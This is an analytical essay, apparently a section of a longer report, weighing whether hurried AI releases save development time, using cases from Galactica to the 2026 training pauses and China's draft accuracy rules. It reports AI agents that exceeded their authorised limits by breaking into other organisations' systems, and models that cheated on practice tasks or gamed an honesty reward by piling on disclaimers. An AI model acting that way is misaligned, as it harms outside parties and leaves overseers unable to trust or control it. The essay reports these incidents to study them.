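Meta never reopened the Galactica demo, but there is little sign that it lost research time. Galactica's code stayed available, and 14 weeks later Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models that it offered to researchers on request. Meta's public AI assistant followed in September 2023. It might have come sooner if Galactica had gone well, but Meta had not published a schedule to compare it with. ChatGPT, which also invented facts, opened 13 days after the Galactica demo closed, and OpenAI never withdrew it.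 People may have forgiven a general assistant for mistakes that they would not accept from a tool for writing scientific papers.

Google had kept its chatbots from the public partly because it feared they would give wrong answers. On 6 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, it announced Bard. An advertisement included an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A European telescope in Chile had taken that picture in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Google had said it would open Bard to the public within weeks and did so on 21 March, so the mistake caused no visible delay. Somebody could have checked the answer in the advertisement in a few minutes, although checking a whole model is far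 harder.

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard. In the launch demonstration, the Bing chatbot misreported figures from the clothing company Gap's financial results. Over the next few days, users found that it could become hostile or strange in long conversations. Microsoft responded on 17 February by limiting people to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It kept the chatbot online throughout, began relaxing the limits four days later, and by June allowed 30 questions per conversation. The limits did not address invented facts in short conversations.

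An accuracy requirement could have blocked all three releases. Without one, the companies were ridiculed and Google's share price fell, but none is known to have paused model training until it had fixed the problem. In an MIT Technology Review article that Hasnain (2022) reposted, the search researcher Chirag Shah predicted that big technology companies would keep releasing such systems because they feel that "otherwise someone else might".

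### Shorter safety tests

Shortened tests give a better idea of the time saved. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, relied on three people who asked to remain anonymous. One of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

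An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the testing team said that a week had been enough, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests and arranged to launch an earlier version if the results were alarming. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

The week covered only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers examined versions of the model from early March to late June, with a focus on its speech. Some of that work came after the May launch, but OpenAI had initially held back certain audio and video features, which let it test one part of the product while selling another.

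Nobody has said how long the compressed tests should have taken. Suppose that they needed a month, so that OpenAI saved three weeks. GPT-4o came out 61 weeks after GPT-4, and with the full tests it would have taken 64, which gives

s = 64/61 ≈ 1.05.

The saving would be much larger if developers had cut months of testing from every model. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeats the claim, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called this reckless. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made testing more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

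Both sides could be right. An automated test can cover in an afternoon what would take people weeks, but it may miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A person who had tested GPT-4 also told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities had come to light only two months into the work.

Taken at face value, cutting six months to one week saves 25 weeks. For a model that takes a year to build, the speed advantage would be (52 + 26)/(52 + 1), or about 1.5. That figure is probably too high, because OpenAI spent part of GPT-4's six months improving the product, and a developer can test early versions of a model while still training the final one.

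By 2026, OpenAI was again spending weeks on at least some tests. It warned about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability on 7 August, then ran further evaluations. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level.

More time does not guarantee that a developer will find the fault. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had seen no warning of such severe misbehaviour in its pre-release checks. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says that the most worrying faults are still difficult to find before release.

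Accuracy is easier to test than most of these dangers. A developer can automatically ask a model thousands of factual questions and count the false answers, so measuring accuracy need not take long. OpenAI already knew in 2022 that ChatGPT invented facts. An accuracy requirement would delay a release mainly when a model failed and the developer had to improve it, so the time saved by shortening safety tests is a poor guide to how much delay such a rule would cause.

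### Policies that respond to rivals

Written policies are further evidence that companies think caution can make them fall behind competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing risks of severe harm. The new version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm.

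Before using the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed and that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to them. It must also announce that it is lowering its safeguards and keep them stronger than the other developer's. The clause covers dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, not everyday false answers. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks under the framework. Persuasion had been the category closest to misinformation, the risk in the 2023 example from Bova and colleagues.

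In February 2026, Anthropic loosened commitments that included a promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that a careful developer could make the world less safe by pausing alone, because others would continue with weaker protections.

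Both arguments may be sincere, but they also suit the companies that make them. Neither company published an estimate of how many months it would lose by pausing. A company might want such a clause even if the delay were short, since a rival that launches a few weeks earlier can still win customers. The policies are therefore evidence of the competitive pressure described in the race models, but not of any particular value of s.

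OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training within six months of Anthropic's change. OpenAI announced its pause just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training.

### The training pauses of 2026

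Both companies paused because their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had exceeded their authorised limits, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI first paused after an incident in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, models practise tasks and a program scores their attempts. OpenAI used the time to make its research systems more secure and to monitor its models more closely.

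OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI does not say which day the hold began, but the run was already on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August, so the hold lasted at least ten days. If it began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, it lasted 39 days.

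OpenAI says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But some research continued during the 39 days, as did work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI then had to stop training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to pause again as AI developed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the same date and adds that OpenAI had barred internet access for training its leading models.

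The two pauses total 25 days, about a third of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October. The largest run may have been on hold for up to 50 of those 73 days.

Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused the riskier part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks after the summer's incidents. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some practice tasks still needed a manual review or a new monitoring program. Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company also briefly stopped its internal cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

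Anthropic's earlier troubles are more informative about rushing because the company has explained what went wrong. By spring 2026 it was producing practice tasks for its models faster than it could check them. Some tasks were broken, and others let a model score well by cheating. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its set of tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the checking system. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks and put them back only after fixing them. Training may have continued during that month, since the freeze applied only to changes to the tasks.

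Anthropic lost much less time by catching a problem sooner. In February, it noticed that a model in training was trying to please an imaginary reviewer and had learned to exploit a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers. The company went back to an earlier copy of the model and lost three days of training. A developer under an accuracy requirement would face a similar problem, because a model that attaches a warning to everything can look cautious without becoming more reliable.

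In November, Anthropic took a longer delay as a precaution. Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". He said that no incident had prompted the decision, so the delay does not count as time lost to haste.

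Opinions differ on how much six weeks matters. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader replied that Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pre-training and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says outsiders can verify neither the original date nor the delay, but notes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in a filing to investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Lifland (2026), a researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development.

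### Adding up the time

The table compares the time each company saved by hurrying its release with the time it lost afterwards. "Reported" means the company or a news organisation gave the figure, and "inferred" means the figure follows from published dates or from an assumption described above.

| Case | Time saved | Time lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Unknown | Public demo lost for good (reported); no visible loss of research time (inferred) |
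| Bard, 2023 | Minutes, for checking the advertisement (inferred) | No visible delay to release (inferred) |
| Bing, 2023 | Unknown | No time offline, but limits on conversations for months (reported) |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Perhaps three weeks (inferred) | Unknown |
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | At most about 25 weeks per model (inferred) | Unknown |
| Anthropic's practice tasks, spring 2026 | Unknown | About a month without changes to the tasks (reported) |
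| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Unknown | 14 days of some training (reported); 10 to 39 days for the largest run (inferred) |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unknown | Several weeks of higher-risk training (reported) |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Unknown | 11 days of training its leading models (reported) |

No row has a reported figure on both sides, so nobody can calculate the net saving for any of these cases. It is still possible to work out when haste would make a company slower. Let T be the time needed to build a model, C the time that proper checks would add, and L the time lost if something goes wrong. If the probability of that happening is q, then on average

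s = (T + C) / (T + qL).

Skipping the checks makes the company slower when the expected delay from failure, qL, is greater than the time the checks take, C. Suppose a model needs a year to build and four weeks to check, and a failure delays the company by seven weeks, about as long as OpenAI's largest run may have been on hold in total. With a 50% chance of failure, the time with checks divided by the expected time without them, s, is 56/55.5, or about 1.01, so the company gains almost nothing by skipping them. If failure is certain, s falls to 56/59, or about 0.95.

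A harsher estimate assumes that OpenAI could have avoided both pauses without spending any time on precautions. Losing 50 days in a year would then give s = 365/(365 + 50), or about 0.88. This estimate is too harsh because much research continued during the pauses, and because better security takes engineers' time whether they do the work before or after release. OpenAI spent the pauses partly on security work it had skipped, so only the extra time taken by doing that work late can make a hurried release slower overall than a careful one.

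The pauses were also short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after its largest run restarted. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November. A few lost weeks can cancel out a few weeks saved on testing, but they are far shorter than the years of extra work that a factor of four implies.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If that were true of all its computing, and progress depended only on computing power, a company without such monitoring would progress 1.2 times as fast. Unlike a two-week pause, the slowdown would last as long as the monitoring did. The true effect must be smaller, because the estimate covers only the computing that OpenAI monitors.

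One company's carelessness can also delay its rivals. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its own incidents, and then paused some of its training. In the basic race model, a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. If a disaster also delays the other companies, rushing saves the industry less time than it saves a single company.

An s below 1 would remove the dilemma in the race model, because the careful company would finish first. But the model assumes that all the lost time comes before the finish, whereas in these cases it often came after the launch. A company could win customers with an early release, lose more time than it had saved, and still be better off for having hurried. Competition could therefore favour early releases even if they slowed the field.

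The case for an s below 1 is weaker for accuracy than for agents that break into computers. OpenAI stopped training in 2026 because its models could do damage before they were released. A model that gets a date wrong poses no such danger inside the company, and none of the developers of the three chatbots that gave false answers is known to have paused training. In 2022 or 2023, a developer that released an inaccurate model early risked its product and its reputation, but probably lost little research time.

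## What public release contributed to later models

A company can keep training models it isn't allowed to sell, so a ban on release would have slowed development only by removing something that release provides, such as data from users, money from customers and investors, pressure from rivals' products, or discoveries by outsiders who try a model. ChatGPT is the central case because its release had the most visible effects of any language model's, and a strict accuracy requirement would have blocked it.

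### A launch and a model already trained

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Sam Altman announced five days later that it had passed a million users. Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI until the start of 2021, gives three reasons for the excitement in the discussion beneath his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk with ordinary people instead of serving programmers, anyone could easily try it, and the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. A leap in ability probably didn't cause the excitement. In his view, the launch closed a gap between what models could do and what people thought they could do.

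The main evidence against a large effect on research is that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT's users and subscribers contributed nothing to its pre-training. OpenAI had started the groundwork even earlier. According to its *GPT-4*, the company had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. It trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of the new system about a year before it released GPT-4.

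An accuracy requirement would have blocked GPT-3 as well as ChatGPT. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, although the model often invented facts. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had begun to build OpenAI's models into its own products. Christiano noted in early 2023 that businesses built on language models were earning hundreds of millions of dollars, and that start-ups were raising money at billion-dollar valuations. Investors who expected no product for years might not have paid for a supercomputer. GPT-4 is good evidence that OpenAI could build a model that capable without releasing ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that it could have done so without selling any language model.

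### Data from users

ChatGPT was released after GPT-4's pre-training but before its final tuning was finished. To teach GPT-4 when to refuse, OpenAI collected requests, sorted them by topic, and rewarded the model for declining the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. These requests came mainly from "production traffic", the messages customers had sent to OpenAI's existing products, but testers wrote some and OpenAI's models generated others. The finished GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

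OpenAI also collected ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as untrue and used them, along with other comparisons, to train the model that scored GPT-4's answers. This effort can't have lasted long, because GPT-4 came out only 15 weeks after ChatGPT.

OpenAI didn't need users to correct made-up claims in answers that should have stuck to a given text. GPT-4 listed the made-up claims in one of its own answers, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version, repeating this up to five times if necessary. OpenAI then used the original and corrected answers as a training pair. Together, the two methods raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA to about 60%, from 30% for an earlier version. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that gain came from users.

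Developers can also pay for much of this data, as OpenAI did when it hired contractors to train InstructGPT. Christiano thinks a chatbot trained only on good sample conversations would have had a similar effect on the public. A limited trial is another substitute for public release. The *GPTV System Card* describes how OpenAI had more than a thousand outside testers use GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, for three months before its release and studied a sample of their requests. An accuracy requirement could make an exception for such trials.

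Losing user data would mainly have made products worse. It would have affected post-training, which at the time needed only a small fraction of the computing power of pre-training. A company without users could still have trained a larger model, but it would have known less about what people wanted from the model and where it fell short.

### Money from customers and investors

Investment could have mattered much more. The computing power used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and the research group Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending. If a ban on release had discouraged investors, it would have affected the spending that did most to make models larger.

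*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains that training a leading model costs a great deal, while answering one more question costs very little. A developer therefore has to release its model and attract many customers to recover what it spent. By September 2023, Microsoft had invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI, Google's parent company had invested in Anthropic, and the chip company Nvidia had invested in two other developers, Cohere and Inflection AI.

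People disagree about how much of this money followed from ChatGPT. Christiano doubted that the public's reaction had raised OpenAI's valuation by even $10 billion, because GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E and the programming model Codex accounted for so much of it. A developer can also show an unreleased model to investors in private. But even an impressed investor has to believe that the company will eventually be allowed to sell something, and a strict accuracy requirement would have put that in doubt.

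Revenue later grew about as fast as the cost of training. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. He describes a flywheel in which companies use revenue to buy compute, use the compute to improve their models, and earn more revenue from the better models. Under a ban on release, investors alone would have had to pay for the compute.

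### Rivals and outside researchers

Google released Bard in response to ChatGPT, and later in 2023 it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI studied the model's likely effect on other countries and concluded that it would mainly increase demand there for competing products.

The rush after ChatGPT may have changed when Google released chatbots more than how quickly it developed the models behind them. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI found no decisive evidence that Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, marked an acceleration in the size of the company's training runs. Epoch considers the model consistent with how those runs had grown over the previous decade.

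A startling release can also slow development by alarming people. One reader of Christiano's post suggested that ChatGPT and the image generators of 2022 would make the public more willing to support regulation. The same reader thought that Google and Microsoft might welcome rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

Outsiders who try a released model find faults that its developer has missed. OpenAI thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer, for being the first to point out publicly that GPT-4 would sometimes carry out a picture request written in Morse code after refusing the same request in English. Outsiders also find methods. Researchers needed access to ChatGPT to test whether it could recognise its own mistakes. Other groups have trained models such as Alpaca on the answers of commercial models, so a release can give competitors training data as well as ideas.

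Developers also spread methods by publishing them, which an accuracy requirement wouldn't prevent. OpenAI published its work on RLHF years before ChatGPT, but when it released GPT-4 it kept the model's size and training method secret. Oliver Habryka, who argued with Christiano beneath the post, thinks that publication alone had little effect. He wrote that apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT. Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind had trained with human feedback and described in September 2022, is a partial counterexample, because its team included Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier led the language-model work on RLHF at OpenAI.

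### Whether the trend changed after ChatGPT

If ChatGPT sped up development, training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training) might have started to grow faster afterwards. The table uses Epoch's estimates for four models that set or nearly set a compute record. The last column gives the average yearly growth since the model in the row above.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Growth per year |
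|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4.5-fold |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.2-fold |

Compute for these four models grew no faster after ChatGPT than before it. Four models are too few to prove much, but Epoch's larger collection shows a similar pattern. Compute for notable models of all kinds grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and 4.4-fold a year between February 2022 and May 2024. The range for the later figure is wide, from 1.5 to 11.8, and Epoch can't rule out an acceleration.

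Epoch found that a steady trend fitted its data on language models better than a trend that jumped once and continued at a new rate. The best date for the jump was November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched, but the match is probably a coincidence. The estimated growth after the jump was 71-fold a year, with a plausible range from about 4-fold to nearly 10,000-fold.

Release may have had an effect even though the trend stayed steady, because growth of four- or fivefold a year becomes harder to pay for every year. In 2024, Dario Amodei expected companies to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. ChatGPT may have brought in the money that kept the trend going. If so, a ban would have slowed that growth.

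It is possible to work out how large that slowdown would have to be. If a ban had permanently halved spending on training compute, and compute had otherwise kept growing 4.4-fold a year, each level of compute would have arrived later by

log 2 / log 4.4 ≈ 0.47 years,

or between five and six months. Cutting spending to a tenth would have caused a delay of about 19 months. These are fixed delays. For development to run at a quarter of its speed, as the factor of four implies, compute would have had to take four years to grow by as much as it really grew in one. Its yearly growth would then have been the fourth root of 4.4, or about 1.45-fold. That would require investors to lose most of their interest in language models for as long as the ban lasted. The effect on the models themselves would have been smaller, since Epoch attributes only about two-thirds of the improvement in language models'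 performance over a decade to scale.

Progress in capability did speed up later. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to greater use of reinforcement learning.

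ChatGPT's launch could have contributed to a change in April 2024, more than 16 months later. Companies that raised money in early 2023 had to buy chips and build data centres before they could use them to train models, so an effect that works through investment should show up late. The two explanations are also compatible, because a company could have paid for its work on reasoning with money that ChatGPT had helped it raise. The date of the change is uncertain, because the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out only in September 2024.

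Comparing progress before and after the launch is difficult because there is little data from before it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses an index that begins with a single result for GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and Epoch advises caution about scores from before 2023. The study found acceleration in three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. It also noted that several changes in training happened within the same few months, so even the effect of reasoning models is hard to isolate. The effect of a product launch more than a year earlier is even harder to isolate.

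### Estimates in weeks

The alternative is to ask informed people for their best guess. OpenAI's forecasters expected that delaying GPT-4's release for longer would reduce "acceleration risk", but OpenAI published no figures. Christiano and Habryka have published numerical estimates, along with some of their reasoning.

Habryka first compared ChatGPT's effect to an additional $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including the big technology companies' own spending. On that estimate, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. The table gives their estimates of how much later artificial general intelligence (or "powerful AI", in the first row) would arrive under different conditions.

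| Condition | Delay | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano had not worked on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI | A few days | Christiano |
| Investment in AI was 2–5% lower for a single year | Less than a week | Christiano |
| Investment in AI stayed 2–5% lower | 1–2 weeks | Christiano |
| OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |

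Habryka's figure is higher partly because he expected much of the additional money to go directly into building general intelligence. He guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as effective as average AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race between Google and Microsoft.

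Both estimates depend on rough totals. Another reader thought the $200 billion to $500 billion figure was too high, because four big technology companies spending $50 billion each would each need about 55,000 people working on AI. If the true total were $100 billion, the same $10 billion would be a 10% increase, and Christiano's one to two weeks would become four or five weeks by proportion.

If general intelligence were otherwise ten years (520 weeks) away, even a 16-week delay would make it take 536/520, or about 1.03, times as long, far less than the factor of four.

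However, these estimates don't describe an accuracy requirement, because they assume that OpenAI alone holds back one product while GPT-3 stays on sale and rivals can still release their own models. Christiano expected the gap between public opinion and reality to close soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. A strict requirement would have blocked GPT-4 too, along with Bard, Claude and every other product that might have had the same effect. The estimates are therefore closer to a lower limit for the effect of a strict rule, and a better guide to the effect of a loose rule that ChatGPT could have met after a few months of extra work.

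### Whether the lost time would stay lost

Christiano also argues that a slowdown would partly undo itself. If developers had made language models less useful, he says, people would have underestimated them for longer. Investors would have spent less at first, then increased their spending more abruptly once they saw what the models could do. He would rather have powerful AI arrive when training runs already cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion, because spending could still rise very quickly from the lower level. He also thinks most of the useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so extra time is worth more then than earlier. He expects such effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

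Catching up takes time, though. Epoch's data contain something like an overhang that developers used up. In 2017, language models were small compared with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Their compute then grew rapidly until they caught up around mid-2020, after which growth in compute for the largest ones slowed to about fivefold a year. Over the whole period from 2017 to 2024, compute for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year. At that rate, a field that had fallen behind a fivefold trend by a factor of ten would need more than three and a half years to catch up. An overhang can therefore shorten a delay, but eliminating the delay can still take years. Developers might catch up faster if the unused chips already existed, but a ban that discouraged investors would have left fewer chips to use.

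OpenAI argues that releasing models gradually lets a company learn from real use what its own tests miss, and that society can adjust to a series of modest changes more easily than to a sudden large one. It described GPT-4's release as a balance between limiting the risks, allowing beneficial uses and "learning from deployment". On this argument, an accuracy requirement would have led to more surprises at release, because the first model to pass would also have been the first that most people had used.

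OpenAI named racing between companies as a danger of releasing GPT-4, and each release adds to the pressure to race. Developers could learn much of what a public release teaches them from a limited trial, without starting a race, although a thousand testers will never find as many faults as millions of users. ChatGPT is also an awkward example of gradual release, because the public experienced it as a sudden jump. Christiano thinks it is reasonable to call the launch "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", even though he thinks it had little effect on timelines.

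In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) rejects the idea that trying to slow AI is futile. Writing three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, she argues that people often hold back valuable technologies out of caution, including nuclear energy and human cloning, and that economic pressure is weaker than many assume. She also objects to treating temporary delays as worthless. One of the ordinary measures she has in mind is for labs to agree on when to pause deploying models, which is close to what an industry-wide accuracy requirement would do.

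The best objection to Grace's case, which she takes from the writer Scott Alexander, is that a slowdown would mostly affect the United States and the more careful companies, leaving others to take the lead. She replies that coordination doesn't require a world government, because people often coordinate through shared norms or because they see that something is against their interests. This reply works better for a danger that threatens developers themselves than for false answers. A company can still profit from a chatbot that tends to invent facts, so it has a reason to break a shared norm. Grace's argument is more convincing about whether governments and companies could have enforced an accuracy requirement than about whether companies would have kept to one voluntarily.

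### Internal use and revenue in 2026

Models now write much of the code at the companies that build them, so a developer can benefit from a model without releasing it. The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a nonprofit research group, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff.

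According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, on the company's version of the Epoch index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Anthropic had not released the models responsible. In informal polls, people using the most capable of these models thought that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The models' measured progress was far below twelvefold.

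Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. From public models alone, Anthropic's progress could look like a single jump with Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. One would expect the opposite if public release were driving the gains. An accuracy requirement before release would not cover internal use, so it would have left this source of speed in place.

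METR's evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a road map for going faster. If he is right, withholding research findings may now slow rivals more than withholding a product would.

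Most of the money for developing models still comes from releasing them. Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of the year and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) puts that spending at 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. Even if all its revenue had gone to compute, Anthropic would have needed investors to cover about half the bill in 2025, but by 2026 revenue from customers was enough to cover all of it.

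Anthropic could nevertheless go without customers for a while. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised. That would pay for about seven years of compute at the rate it spent in the first half of 2026. Some of that compute serves customers, so a ban on release would free it for research.

But Anthropic plans to increase its spending. It has signed agreements for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the next decade, almost six times the total it has raised. At an average of about $81 billion a year, its cash would last around 20 months. The final cost may be lower because some agreements are conditional. Anthropic could probably still continue its research with little change through a ban of a few months. A ban of several years would cut off its revenue and give investors much less reason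 to make up the loss.

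## Rules that tied release to accuracy

The closest real examples of an accuracy requirement came from China and Italy, and neither stayed strict for long. In April 2023, a few weeks after Bova and colleagues imagined a ban on models that invent information, China's internet regulator proposed a similar rule, but it dropped the strict wording in July. Italy's data protection authority had meanwhile forced ChatGPT offline for four weeks, partly because the chatbot made false statements about people.

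### China's draft and what became of it

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. The table compares the draft with the final rules from July, using the English texts in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

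| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model generates | "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is accurate | Providers take "effective measures" to make it more accurate |
| After a forbidden answer | Filter it, and retrain within three months so that it does not recur | Deal promptly with illegal content, for example by retraining |
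| Security assessment | Every service, before it opens to the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research not offered to the public | Unclear | Exempt |

The draft required output to be accurate, while the final text only requires companies to make an effort, so a company can comply and still release a model that gets facts wrong. Read literally, the draft was stricter than a ban on confident fabrication, because it made no exception for false answers that the model had hedged. But the three months for retraining suggest that the CAC expected some false answers after launch. For offences that no other law covered, the draft added fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), which would hardly have troubled a large company. It also let regulators suspend a service, which would have been a serious penalty even for a large company.

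Critics thought companies could not comply. Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the accuracy demand "a potentially insurmountable hurdle", and in another article criticized the draft for not defining "true and accurate". In DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert reactions, Kimball Chen pointed out that models learn patterns from text that is partly false, and asked whether an incomplete answer would count as true. He expected the rule to discourage companies from selling products and to make them spend more than Western rivals on checking data and answers.

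Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, was more worried about the clause on training data. She thought it could conceivably push Chinese teams to build better filters, but would more likely make it hard for them to assemble the enormous datasets they needed to keep up. This is one of the few ways an accuracy rule could slow training directly, because a company can't leave the checking until after training if the law restricts what it trains on. Sun and Zeng report in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* that lawyers and companies in China made a similar objection. Developers rely on the open internet and on text written by other models, and nobody can vouch for all of it. Companies that built on open-source models also often didn't know what data the original developers had used.

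People also disagreed about whether the draft covered research. In DigiChina's translation, the draft applies to the "research, development, and use" of products as well as to services for the public. Toner found this odd because the other articles concerned providers. Sun and Zeng think the translation is misleading and that the Chinese text covered research and development only if they led to a service for the public.

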